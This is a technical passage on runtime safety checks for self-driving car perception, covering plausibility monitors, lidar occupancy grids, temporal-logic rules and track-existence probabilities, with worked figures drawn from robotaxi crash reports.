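Neither company reported a missed or false detection. As far as the documents show, the sensors gave usable information about the bus's rear section and the pickup, and the errors came from combining it with assumptions that usually hold. The two halves of a bus normally move together, and vehicles usually go where they point. A gate or plausibility check based on the same assumptions would not have helped, and could have rejected the correct detections.

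### Braking on measured distance

One safeguard is a separate rule that brakes when the measured gap is closing too fast, whatever the prediction. The rule can calculate the deceleration needed to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead keeps its present speed:

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

A car closing at 8 m/s on a bus 8 m away must decelerate at 4 m/s² to avoid hitting it. If the rule triggers at that deceleration, the car brakes even though its software predicts that the bus will speed up again.

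This would probably have prevented the Cruise collision or made it milder, since the rear of the bus was visible and the car seems to have needed only slightly more time. However, the rule must take its closing speed from the sensors rather than the tracker, because the assumption about the front section could have distorted the tracker's speed estimate, and the rule would then fail along with the tracker. Radar measures closing speed directly, and with lidar it can be calculated from successive distances to the same surface.

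The Waymo case is harder because the relative speed was low. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the required deceleration reaches 4 m/s² only when the gap shrinks to 0.5 m, which is hardly more than a typical position error, so the rule would also need a minimum gap. It would also have to use the pickup's measured outline to decide whether it was in the way, because the predicted path apparently showed the pickup moving clear.

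Cars often close in on a vehicle that is still partly in their lane but about to leave it, such as one turning into a side street. A rule to brake early for all such vehicles would cause a lot of needless braking, which can lead to rear-end collisions. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told NHTSA about two collisions in April 2024 in which motorcycles hit its test cars from behind. In Las Vegas, the car had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly from behind and crossed the car's lane from left to right, and the software braked hard because it wrongly predicted a collision. Zoox argued that neither problem was a safety defect, but it filed a recall in March 2025 after NHTSA disagreed.

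The formula above also relies on a prediction, that the vehicle ahead will keep its speed. It is a useful backup because it makes fewer assumptions than a model of buses or trailers and predicts only a second or two ahead. Triggering it only when firm braking is needed limits false alarms but leaves less room for error.

### Allowing for what a hidden part might do

Cruise's software could also have increased its uncertainty about the front section's position and speed once it was out of sight. Suppose the bus was moving at 5 m/s when the front section disappeared, and that it might brake at up to 2 m/s² but would not speed up. After two seconds, the front section could be up to 4 m behind the position predicted at constant speed, and its speed could be anywhere from 1 to 5 m/s. This range would give the planner a reason to slow down that a single estimate of 5 m/s would not.

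Measurements of the rear can narrow the range again, because the joint keeps the two halves of the bus moving at nearly the same speed on a straight road. When the rear slowed down, the software could have lowered its estimate of the hidden front's speed too. From Cruise's account, it seems to have used the connection only in the other direction, to predict the visible rear from the hidden front. In a Kalman filter that tracked both sections together, the measurements of the rear would increasingly determine the estimate for the whole bus while the front was hidden.

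Judging by Waymo's account, this would not have helped in Phoenix, because the account doesn't mention anything being hidden from view. The software would have had to become less certain for another reason, such as a vehicle facing the wrong way or a trailer staying at an angle on a straight road. Both are easy to describe in hindsight, but the designers would have had to anticipate them.

When software becomes less certain about how an object is moving, it must still assume the object is there. In San Francisco in May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says that at speeds below 0.5 m/s, the car could lose track of a person lying in certain places next to it and drive off. In the Cruise collision, by contrast, the software was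 too sure of how a hidden object was moving.

### Keeping a second motion model

In both 2023 cases, a much simpler model would have made a better prediction. For the bus, the model only had to treat the visible rear section as an ordinary vehicle that was slowing down. For the pickup, a constant-velocity model would have worked if it took the direction of travel from successive positions instead of from the way the pickup faced. A car can run such a model alongside its more detailed one, though this takes some extra computation.

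The software then needs a way to tell when the detailed model is failing, and comparing one frame with the next may not be enough. If the pickup is moving at 10 m/s and the model wrongly adds 3.4 m/s of sideways motion, the model adds 0.34 m of error every tenth of a second. With the Kalman gain of 0.36 from the worked example of the car ahead, the prediction would settle 0.34/0.36, or about 0.9 m, to the left of the pickup's true position. The gate in that example accepts differences of up to 1.3 m, so most detections would still pass, and each would pull the estimate back before the error became obvious. But a prediction made a full second earlier would be at least 3.4 m off. Software that stored its predictions and compared them with what happened a second later would find the fault quickly, and would find it again every second while the car followed the pickup.

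For the bus, this comparison might have come too late. A bus braking at 2 m/s² is only 0.25 m short of the constant-speed prediction after half a second, and 1 m short after a second. It is safer to plan for both models' predictions and slow down if either leads to a collision.

Another Zoox recall shows why a self-driving car should not commit to one prediction, even one that seems cautious. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas approached a passenger car that was creeping towards its lane from the side. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it expected the car to keep moving forward, but the car stopped to give way and the two collided. Nobody was hurt. Zoox updated its vehicles on 16 and 17 April, and the recall covered 270 of them.

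Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) lists the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would proceed into the robotaxi's lane. Expecting a car to pull out is usually the careful assumption, but here the robotaxi used it to choose a path that was unsafe if the car stopped. A second model in which the car stopped could have revealed that danger before the robotaxi steered.

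Zoox found that the fault led to a collision only at speeds above 40 mph. The filing does not explain the threshold, but stopping distance is a likely reason. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 27 m to stop from 40 mph and 15 m from 30 mph, so a slower car has more opportunity to correct a wrong prediction once the other driver's intention becomes clear.

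## Intel's perception monitor: checking reported motion against physical limits

The Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars relied on predictions of what a particular vehicle would do next. A plausibility check assumes much less, because it tests only whether a real road user could have moved the way the perception software reports, given limits on acceleration and turning and the requirement that motion be continuous.

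Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues at Intel Labs in Germany published an early monitor of this kind, including its formulas and most of its settings, in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021). The monitor is a separate program that receives the main software's object list and flags entries that are probably wrong. Intel designed it to protect the input to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's rules for keeping a safe distance. The paper covers only error detection, but suggests that the planner could assume the worst about a flagged object.

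Intel designed the monitor to catch position errors of about 1 m and speed errors of about 3 m/s. A 1 m error can put a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb, and Intel gives 3 m/s as the typical difference in speed between a standing and a moving pedestrian.

### Three tests on two successive reports

The plausibility check takes two successive reports of the same object, each with a position (x, y), a speed v and a heading θ. Below, 1 marks the earlier report, 2 marks the later one, and Δt is the time between them. The monitor first estimates the turn rate ω and the acceleration a that would connect the two reports:

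ω = (θ₂ − θ₁) / Δt

a = (v₂ − v₁) / Δt

It then predicts the later position from the earlier report, using a version of the constant turn rate and acceleration model that is accurate over short intervals:

x̂₂ = x₁ + v₁·Δt·cos θ₁ + ½·Δt²·(a·cos θ₁ − v₁·ω·sin θ₁)

ŷ₂ = y₁ + v₁·Δt·sin θ₁ + ½·Δt²·(a·sin θ₁ + v₁·ω·cos θ₁)

Next, the monitor calculates how much measurement error could have distorted these results, assuming that the errors in position, speed and heading are independent. For the acceleration, two speeds that each have an uncertainty σᵥ give

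σₐ = √2·σᵥ / Δt

With a speed uncertainty of 1 m/s and reports 0.1 s apart, σₐ is 14 m/s².

Finally, the monitor flags the object if it fails any of three tests:

- **Turn rate:** |ω| minus its uncertainty exceeds 450° per second (the paper writes this as 90° in 0.2 s).
- **Acceleration:** a − σₐ is above 7 m/s², or a + σₐ is below −7 m/s².
- **Position:** the distance between the predicted and reported positions exceeds the uncertainty of the prediction plus that of the report.

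These tests can accept a correct detection that a tracker's gate would reject, such as the detection of the car that braked at 7 m/s² during a one-second gap. If the new report includes the car's lower speed, Intel's monitor estimates an acceleration of −7 m/s², which is within the limit. It then uses that acceleration to predict the car's position, and the prediction matches the reported position. But if the reported speed came from the tracker and was still the old value, the prediction would be 3.5 m too far ahead, and the position test could flag a correct position.

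The acceleration limit can also make the monitor reject real motion. In Tempe, police measured an average deceleration of about 9 m/s² for a braking Volvo. When reports are 0.1 s apart, σₐ is so large that the monitor would easily accept such a stop. Over a one-second gap, σₐ falls to 1.4 m/s². Adding this to −9 m/s² gives −7.6 m/s², which is still beyond the limit, so the monitor would flag a correct report of an emergency stop.

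### The smallest sudden speed error the monitor catches

Suppose a car is driving at a steady speed and a single report overstates that speed by an amount e. The estimated acceleration is then e/Δt, and the acceleration test flags the report if

e > 7·Δt + √2·σᵥ

With 0.1 s between reports and a speed uncertainty of 1 m/s, the threshold is 2.1 m/s, of which 0.7 m/s comes from the physical limit and 1.4 m/s allows for measurement error. A jump of 2 m/s between reports therefore passes, even though it implies an acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can deliver.

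The turn-rate test is even looser. Intel assumed a heading uncertainty of 10°, so the monitor flags a reported heading only if it changes by at least about 59° in 0.1 s. A car cornering hard at 10 m/s turns by about 4° in that time. In practice, the test catches little except a box whose reported heading suddenly turns sideways or flips front to back.

Intel used the same acceleration limits for every road user. Other researchers set separate limits for each type, but use them to clean recorded data rather than to monitor perception in a moving car. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) discards recorded trajectories that exceed its limits for vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians. It bases the cyclist and pedestrian limits on motion patterns in its own dataset, because little research exists on what those road users can do. *HERMES*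 (2026), which predicts conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, removes pedestrian observations above 3.0 m/s or 4.0 m/s².

The last two columns below show the smallest sudden speed errors that Intel's test would catch with these limits, again with 0.1 s between reports and a speed uncertainty of 1 m/s.

| Source of the limits | Road user | Acceleration limits (m/s²) | Speed too high by (m/s) | Speed too low by (m/s) |
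|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buerkle and colleagues | All | −7 to +7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction* | Vehicles | −10 to +6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction* | Cyclists | −4 to +2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction* | Pedestrians | −3 to +2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| *HERMES* | Pedestrians | −4 to +4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Reducing the acceleration limit from 10 to 2 m/s² lowers the smallest speed error the monitor can catch only from 2.4 to 1.6 m/s. Halving the speed uncertainty while keeping Intel's original limit would lower it to 1.4 m/s.

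Strict limits also pose a risk on the road that is absent in data cleaning, since a limit of 3 m/s would flag a child running into the street at 4 m/s. Limits set by class also require the software to classify the object correctly, and Uber's software never settled on the correct class in Tempe.

Even a very loose limit can catch gross errors. *Comparing Monocular and Multi-View 3D Pedestrian Reconstruction Strategies for Urban Intersection Sensing* (2026) found that a single-camera method produced pedestrian speeds of up to 40 m/s. The tracker had sometimes joined two people into one track, and the estimated distance of people far from the camera jumped around. The paper treats speeds above 12.4 m/s as impossible because no human has sprinted faster. That threshold would still accept a pedestrian wrongly reported at 10 m/s.

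### Speed errors and offsets that persist

If every report overstates a car's speed by the same amount, the estimated acceleration stays at zero and only the position test can catch the error. This test compares how far the car should have moved at its reported speed with the change in its reported position.

The difference between the two distances is small over such short intervals. Intel's theoretical analysis assumes a position uncertainty of 0.1 m in each direction, which makes the total allowance in the position test at least 0.28 m. To be detected, a persistent speed error must therefore exceed 2.8 m/s if reports arrive every 0.1 s, and 5.7 m/s if they arrive every 0.05 s. Buerkle and colleagues found that comparing reports further apart usually helps, because the difference grows with time.

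If the software reported a walking pedestrian as standing still, the report would pass the monitor's check, because the 17 cm that Elaine Herzberg walked in a tenth of a second is well within the allowance.

The monitor cannot detect a constant position offset this way. Suppose a car is 20 m ahead but the software reports it at 22 m, with the same 2 m error in every frame. The offset cancels when the monitor subtracts one position from the next, so the reported speed, heading and displacement all agree. Tighter limits would not help, because the reported motion is correct. An offset that grows slowly can also pass. If it increases by 0.1 m per frame, no single step exceeds the allowance, but after three seconds the reported position is off by 3 m.

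### The lidar grid

To catch constant offsets, Intel supplemented the plausibility check by comparing the object list directly with raw lidar data. The monitor divides a 100 m by 100 m area around the ego vehicle into 0.5 m squares. It discards lidar points on the ground and on things the car can pass under. Each remaining point raises the probability that its square is occupied.

The monitor then marks the area that each listed object should cover, plus a 0.1 m margin. If no square in that area has an occupancy probability of at least 0.8, it treats the object as a false detection. If a square with a probability above 0.8 lies outside every object's area, it reports a missed detection. In the example above, the lidar points from the back of the car are 20 m away, but the reported box begins at 22 m, so they fall outside it and reveal the error.

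The size of the squares limits how precisely the monitor can detect offsets. In the worst case, it detects an offset only if it exceeds √2 × (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.85 m, plus an allowance for uncertainty in the object's edges. Most offsets are detectable at smaller sizes, because the points are not usually in the least favourable part of a square.

The grid reliably catches only errors that place an object too far away. If the software reports the same car at 18 m instead of 20 m and gives it a length of 4.5 m, the box extends from 18 to 22.5 m. The real lidar points at 20 m fall inside the box, so the grid misses the error. The authors argue that placing an object too close is usually harmless because it makes the ego vehicle more cautious. It can still cause needless braking.

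### What the simulator tests showed

Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor mainly in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They took the simulator's exact list of objects, changed some positions or speeds, and counted how many of these errors the monitor detected. They used two scenes, a residential area where pedestrians crossed at random and an urban junction with pedestrians and vehicles. Each scene produced more than 1,000 object states. The table gives the approximate sizes above which the monitor reliably detected errors.

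| Injected error | Plausibility check | Lidar grid with 0.5 m squares |
|---|---|---|
| Transient position error | 0.4 m | 0.7 m |
| Persistent position error | Not caught | 0.7 m |
| Transient speed error | 2 m/s | Not caught |
| Persistent speed error | 6 m/s | Not caught |

In the pedestrian scene, the plausibility check found more than 95% of transient position errors above 0.4 m. It found fewer when the researchers injected errors more often, because errors in successive frames began to resemble a constant offset. It also did slightly worse at the junction, where objects moved faster and in more varied ways. With 0.2 m squares, the grid caught persistent offsets of 0.4 m or more.

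The monitor therefore met Intel's target for position errors and for sudden speed errors, but missed it by a factor of two for persistent speed errors. A car needs a sensor that measures speed directly, such as radar, to catch those.

To measure false alarms, the researchers added random noise to the true positions instead of errors. The grid gave no false alarms with noise of up to about 0.3 m, and the plausibility check's false-alarm rate stayed below 5 in 1,000. A car that tracks 30 objects at ten frames a second produces 300 reports a second, so if that rate applies to each report, the check could raise up to 1.5 false alarms a second. This would be tolerable if the planner responded by leaving more room for one frame, but not if every alarm triggered the brakes.

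The plausibility check took an average of 5 ms for about 30 objects on a fast desktop processor, and 13 ms on a slower Intel Atom chip that could meet automotive safety standards. The grid took 12 ms on the desktop processor and 18 ms on the Atom. The paper's conclusion gives Atom figures that are 1 ms lower. Both parts fit within a cycle of 50 to 100 ms, even though the plausibility check was written in unoptimised Python.

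### Errors from real detectors

Injected errors are simpler than the errors of a real detector. *EMPERROR* (2024), a model that imitates a detector's mistakes to test planners, shows that these mistakes depend on the surrounding scene. Simple random-error models miss such patterns, including duplicate detections of one object. Duplicates are hard for Intel's monitor to catch because the extra box moves as plausibly as the real one. If the extra box overlaps the real car, it also contains real lidar points, so both parts of the monitor accept it.

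Missed detections are not random either. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) compares random dropout with misses modelled on a real lidar detector. Under the realistic model, a truck or bus ahead can hide the vehicles beyond it and leave a lasting empty area. A check that needs two reports of an object cannot catch one that never appears in the list. Only the grid could reveal such an object, but not if it is hidden behind a truck.

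The 2021 tests also show this limit. At the simulated junction, the grid found at most about 90% of position errors, however large the errors were, because the true object list included objects that the lidar could not see. The detection rate levelled off at a similar figure on real lidar recordings from the nuScenes dataset, where the researchers again injected the errors.

A follow-up from the same laboratory used a real detector's mistakes. In *Safe Perception*, Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that using software to remove lidar noise and road-surface points without affecting safety is not as easy in practice as their earlier work assumed. Their new filter always keeps points that stand clearly above the road or rise steeply from it. For doubtful points, it also uses two neural networks, which can add points but cannot remove the clear ones.

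Intel's researchers tested the monitor with PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, on Lyft recordings that contained 3,046 relevant objects. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, PointPillars missed 90 objects and produced 9 false detections. Adding the monitor reduced the misses to 4 but raised the false detections to 62. The 4 objects still missed were heavily hidden, each behind a vehicle that was closer to the ego vehicle and that the monitor had detected. Sources of false alarms included overhanging branches, roadside plants and spray behind a car on a wet road.

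The test frames came from the same drives as the training frames, which probably inflates the neural networks' scores. However, the height rule alone, which needs no training, missed only 15 objects and gave 41 false alarms. This result is good evidence for the lidar comparison but not for the motion tests, because the 2022 monitor does not use an object's history. The learned monitor in *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) has the harder task of predicting misses from a detector's internal signals. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it raised false alarms on 76% of the error-free frames.

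### Rules written in temporal logic

Intel's tests are fixed formulas. Engineers can write other rules about detections in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold before, after or until something else, without programming a new monitor for each rule. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that checks such rules while the perception software runs.

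One of their rules covers consistent detection. For every object in the current frame:

- **if** its confidence is above 0.8 and it is away from the edges of the image,
- **then** the previous frame must contain the same object with a confidence above 0.7.

The edge condition prevents alarms for objects just entering the camera's view. The rule catches ghosts that appear suddenly in the middle of the image, and real objects that the detector missed or detected with low confidence one frame earlier. A violation means that the detections in one of the two frames are probably wrong, but it doesn't identify which frame.

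The rule also flags a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, even though that detection is correct. A violation can therefore justify further checks or extra caution, but not deleting the object. The rule only compares objects in the current frame with earlier observations, so it gives no alarm when an object disappears. Catching that would require the reverse rule, that every object detected with confidence in the previous frame must still exist in the current one.

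A second rule requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. This sets a speed limit that depends on the object's width and the frame rate. A pedestrian who appears 0.5 m wide can move sideways by up to 0.35 m per frame without being flagged, which is 3.5 m/s at ten frames a second and 10.5 m/s at thirty. At the lower rate, the rule would flag a running person even if the camera were still.

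The printed formula for this rule contains a logical error. It requires some object in the previous frame to satisfy "if this is the same object, then the boxes overlap". Any different object satisfies that condition automatically, so the rule can pass whenever the previous frame contains another object. Replacing "if ... then" with "and" would fix it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the tool in CARLA with a camera-based detector and tracker, in scenes that included a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road. Checking either rule took less than a millisecond with ten objects, but the time grows exponentially with the number of objects that a rule compares at once. They report only these computing times, not how many errors the rules catch.

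The more expressive logic in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* can also require every three-dimensional box to contain at least one lidar point, which resembles Intel's grid test for false detections. It works on recorded data and also exposed inconsistent labels in public driving datasets. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply temporal rules directly to a neural network's internal representation of its input instead of to an object list. They tested this on robot manipulation, not driving.

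### Checking a single radar frame

A heading that is wrong by the same amount in every frame can pass Intel's tests, much as a constant offset does. The position test can reveal the error only if the car moves far enough between frames. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, November 2026) presents a check that needs no past observations. It is meant for the last moments before a crash, when an object may appear too suddenly for a tracker to follow. A small heading error matters then, because a car that travels 20 m at 5° to its predicted direction ends up 1.7 m to one side of the predicted path.

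A neural network first estimates a car's position, size and heading from one radar frame. The check then calculates what the radar should have measured if that estimate were right, including which sides of the car face the sensor and how strongly each should reflect. It also accounts for the wheels, which return a range of speeds because the top of a rolling tyre moves forward at twice the car's speed while the bottom is momentarily still.

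The program compares this expected pattern with the real one by where the radar points lie along the car's edges, how many there are, and how strong they are. For each, it uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to turn it into the other. It repeats the comparison with the box rotated in 1° steps from −10° to +10° and chooses the rotation with the best total score.

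On 1,192 test frames, the correction reduced the share with a heading error of 5° or more from 23.7% to 15.9%, and the median error from 2.24° to 1.84°. But when the researchers gave the program the car's true heading on a separate set of frames, it still rotated the box by 3.35° on average. The correction therefore helps most when the network's estimate is far off, and can worsen an estimate that was already good.

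The program also always selects one of the 21 headings. It rescales the scores within each frame, so they show which heading fits best but not whether it fits well. A heading that is off by 90° stays badly wrong. All the data came from one car, recorded indoors by a stationary radar with a range of 25 m, and the researchers expect other sensors to need new settings. The check would not have helped with the towed pickup in Phoenix, because that vehicle really was at an angle.

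Because radar measures speed directly, it can also be used to check whether an object's stored history still applies. *SGDet3D++* (Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that carries information about each object from frame to frame and replaces that history only when the current radar speed contradicts it. Uber's software, by contrast, dropped the history whenever the object's class changed. In tests, the detector kept 96% of the history that agreed with the object's motion and caught 76% of the contradictions. Radar measures only motion along its line of sight, so contradictions in sideways motion are much harder to detect.

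*Doppler RaDAR Single-Frame Anomaly Detection and Consistency Assessment* (2026) describes a related method that tests whether a radar spectrum fits the estimated speed of the vehicle carrying the sensor. This test also matters for other objects, because a radar on a moving car measures their speed relative to the car's.

### When an alarm should stop the car

A monitor that can brake needs stricter rules than one that only warns the planner. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose safety layer uses a lidar method guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. When the main software misses an obstacle, the safety layer can override it, but only by stopping the car completely. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) requires a majority of independent perception models to confirm each object in a safety zone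 around the car. This suppresses ghost objects, but a real pedestrian also goes unconfirmed if only one model detects them.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, November 2026) describes a monitor that has its own lidar and can apply the brakes. It watches only the area that the car's body will sweep through on its planned path. Once it has a reliable estimate of an object's motion, it predicts whether the object and the car will collide. To keep one noisy measurement from stopping the car, it brakes only if the danger persists over several consecutive scans, instead of using a vote.

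The car gets closer to an obstacle while the monitor waits for confirmation, just as it does while a tracker confirms a new track, so the monitor treats new objects differently. A lidar gives an object's position at once but its speed only after several scans, so the monitor can brake based on position alone before it has a reliable track. It normally still waits for a set number of scans, but it brakes immediately if the object is already close and blocks enough of the path. Uber's one-second delay had no such exception. But the exception also means that a dense cloud of spray just ahead, like the one that caused an error in Intel's 2022 monitor, might trigger an immediate stop.

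## How long to believe in an object the detector no longer reports

When a detector stops reporting a tracked car, a plausibility check has no new report to test. The car may have turned off the road, or the detector may be missing it. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, the tracker has a history but no new detections, and its designers must choose how long it should rely on that history.

### The probability that a tracked object exists

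Instead of only counting consecutive misses, a probabilistic tracker stores a number r for each track, the probability that the object exists. Let d be the probability that the detector reports an object that is there, and assume that it never reports one that is absent. After a miss, Bayes' rule gives

r_new = r·(1 − d) / (1 − r·d)

Suppose the tracker is 99.9% sure that there is a car ahead, and the detector misses such a car in 10% of frames. One miss lowers its confidence to 99%, a second to 91% and a third to 50%. After five misses, or half a second at ten frames a second, the tracker's confidence is down to 1%.

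This calculation treats misses as independent, which they rarely are. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the detector has just become unable to detect the car and will stay that way. In the other 95% of cases, it still misses the car in one frame out of ten. The chance of three misses in a row for a car that is really there is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, instead of 0.001. After three misses, the belief that the car is there is still 0.98.

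The probability is also still 0.98 after a hundred misses, because a permanently undetectable car produces no detections, and neither does an absent one. A tracker that used only this rule would therefore never drop the car.

### A hidden state that can change

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, avoid both extremes by giving each tracked object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", that can change from frame to frame. They model the changes as a Markov chain, which means that the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. The tracker cannot observe this state, so it stores q, the probability that the object is detectable. A detection sets q to 1. After a miss, the two probabilities become

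r_new = r·(1 − q·d) / (1 − r·q·d)

q_new = q·(1 − d) / (1 − q·d)

where d is now the chance that the detector reports a detectable object. Before the next frame, q moves part of the way back towards its long-run average s:

q_next = s + h·(q_new − s)

The number h sets how persistent the state is. Misses are independent again when h = 0, and an undetectable object stays undetectable forever when h = 1.

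In the paper's example, a lidar detector loses a dark, distant car for three frames and then finds it again. The data come from KITTI, a public dataset of drives around Karlsruhe. If misses are independent and each has a 5% chance, the belief that the car exists falls from 0.999 to 0.11. Motro and Ghosh then assume that cars are detectable 95% of the time and that the detectability state has a half-life of one frame, so h = 0.5. With these assumptions, the belief falls only to about 0.87. The first miss has a probability of 2.5%, because the detector saw the car in the previous frame, but each further miss has a probability of 52.5%.

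The table extends this calculation and compares it with the two simpler rules. In the last two columns, cars are undetectable 5% of the time on average, and the detector always reports a detectable car.

| Misses in a row | Independent misses (10%) | 5% chance of a permanent failure | Markov chain, half-life 1 frame | Markov chain, half-life 10 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
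| 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 9 | Below 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| 14 | Below 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The half-life therefore has much the same effect as a fixed limit on misses. With a half-life of ten frames, a car that was visible a moment ago rarely becomes undetectable, so the first miss lowers the belief that the car exists by a lot, and later misses lower it only a little. After five seconds of misses, the belief is about 0.12. A full tracker also allows for objects leaving the area, which lowers the belief further.

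If the belief stays high until the car reappears, the tracker is more likely to attach the new detection to the old track than to start a new track with no history. The hidden state also helps with sudden manoeuvres. If the detector has been reporting a car steadily, a miss in the next frame is unlikely, so a detection in an unexpected place is more likely to be that car braking or swerving.

### Remembering ghosts as well

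Persistent false detections cause the opposite error. In another of the paper's examples, the detector mistakes a group of objects (a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles) for a car, with a confidence of only 0.15. A standard tracker treats repeated reports as independent evidence, so a few frames raise its belief that the car exists to 0.998.

Motro and Ghosh's tracker keeps such objects but stores the probability that each one is real. It assumes that ghosts rarely move and tend to disappear when the ego vehicle sees them from another angle. In one sequence, it quickly estimated that a series of low-confidence detections was moving at over 6 m/s, which raised the probability that the object was a real vehicle. Motion can't raise the probability for a parked car, but it can still rise if the car remains visible as the ego vehicle drives past.

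The 2019 experiments used ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles and detectors of that period. The scores below are MOTA, a standard tracking measure that starts at 100 and subtracts points for missed objects, false objects and confused identities.

| Detector | Full tracker | Without the "detectable" state | Without the memory of ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, a neural network for lidar | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
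| VoxelJones, a simpler lidar detector | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
| Camera with sparse lidar | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

Remembering ghosts improved the scores by 5 to 14 points, while the "detectable" state added at most 1.3 points. Motro and Ghosh suggest that with PointRCNN there were few unexpected misses for this state to account for, because the tracker already accepted low-confidence detections and allowed for blocked views. The measure also counts every missed vehicle in every frame equally, so missing the car directly ahead for one second barely changes the total, even though it matters far more than a hundred brief misses of parked cars.

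### The stopped car ahead

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses a scenario in which such a failure causes a crash. The ego vehicle is approaching a stopped car, and its tracker drops the car after the detector misses it nine times in a row. Five more misses lead to a collision. The scenario comes from *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), which worked out the numbers from physics and simulation.

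The ego vehicle travels at 11.11 m/s (40 km/h) and receives ten frames a second. It starts braking at 2.01 m/s² when it is 34.7 m from a stopped car, which would stop it 4 m short of the car. In the worst case found, the tracker drops the car when the gap is 19.65 m. By then the ego vehicle has slowed to 7.9 m/s, but its planner treats the road as clear and accelerates at 3.02 m/s². After 0.48 seconds, it is doing 9.4 m/s with 15.5 m left, almost exactly the distance it needs to stop at its maximum braking rate of 2.86 m/s². If it accelerates for a fifth frame, it can no longer stop in time.

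At that point the collision would still be mild, at a little over 1 m/s. If the ego vehicle accelerated for a full second before braking, it would hit the car at almost 8 m/s. The calculation also assumes weak brakes. With a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², it allows about 0.9 seconds of mistaken acceleration instead of 0.48.

The number of misses the ego vehicle can tolerate without a collision is thus the track's lifetime plus the few frames in which it can still correct the mistake. Raising the lifetime from 9 to 20 misses would increase the total from 14 to 25, which is enough if the detector recovers within about two seconds. If the detector never recovers, a longer lifetime only delays the collision. Even a track that lasted the 5.5 seconds needed to stop from 11.11 m/s would expire with the ego vehicle standing 4 m behind the car, and the ego vehicle would then pull away and drive into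 it.

Salay and colleagues also estimated how often 14 misses would occur. The lidar detector PointPillars missed the car ahead in about 5% of suitable KITTI frames. Assuming independent misses and allowing for sampling error, they calculated that the chance of 14 misses was at most about 1 in 10,000 for each approach to a stopped car. Most of that figure comes from crowded scenes, for which they had only 67 frames.

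They acknowledge that the assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. These repeated misses could easily outweigh everything else in the estimate. If one stopped car in a thousand were persistently undetectable, the chance of failure would be ten times their limit.

A tracker could in principle keep tracks longer when its detector is unreliable, if it could recognise the conditions that cause this. Salvi and colleagues trained monitors to predict a camera detector's misses from the weather, the type of road, the time of day and the image quality. Their own monitor, which uses human-readable rules, caught none of the hazardous misses of a car ahead and raised false alarms on 3% of the images. A neural network caught about 85% of them, but raised false alarms on 77% of the images. These results are discouraging for adjusting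 how long tracks are kept to the conditions, though the tests used single images and so did not measure how long misses last.

### What a long lifetime costs

If the car ahead turns into a side street just as the detector loses it, a tracker with a long track lifetime will continue to report it in the lane. The ego vehicle will brake for the absent car until the track expires, then accelerate back to its old speed. Neither Salay nor Salvi measured the effect of this unnecessary braking, but the braking and acceleration rates in their scenario allow a rough calculation.

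| Track lifetime | Speed lost from 11.11 m/s | Delay to the journey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 1.8 m/s | 0.1 s |
| 3 s | 6.0 m/s | 1.4 s |
| 5.5 s | 11.1 m/s (a full stop) | 4.6 s |

The delay grows with the square of the lifetime. At this gentle braking rate, a lifetime of about a second adds almost no delay, so the nine-miss limit looks short for a stopped car directly ahead. At motorway speed, or with harder braking, the main drawback is the risk of being hit from behind.

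A tracker can reduce this problem by considering why the detector reported nothing. Motro and Ghosh use lidar returns to estimate whether something is blocking the view of each tracked object. A missed detection then sharply lowers the estimated probability that an object exists if it should be in plain view, but barely changes it if the object is behind a truck. Raw measurements can also indicate whether an object is still there. If laser pulses pass through a tracked car's predicted position and hit the road beyond, the car has almost certainly gone. If laser or radar echoes come back from inside the predicted box, that is good reason to keep the track. Xu and colleagues use radar echoes in this way.

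### Objects the detector has never reported

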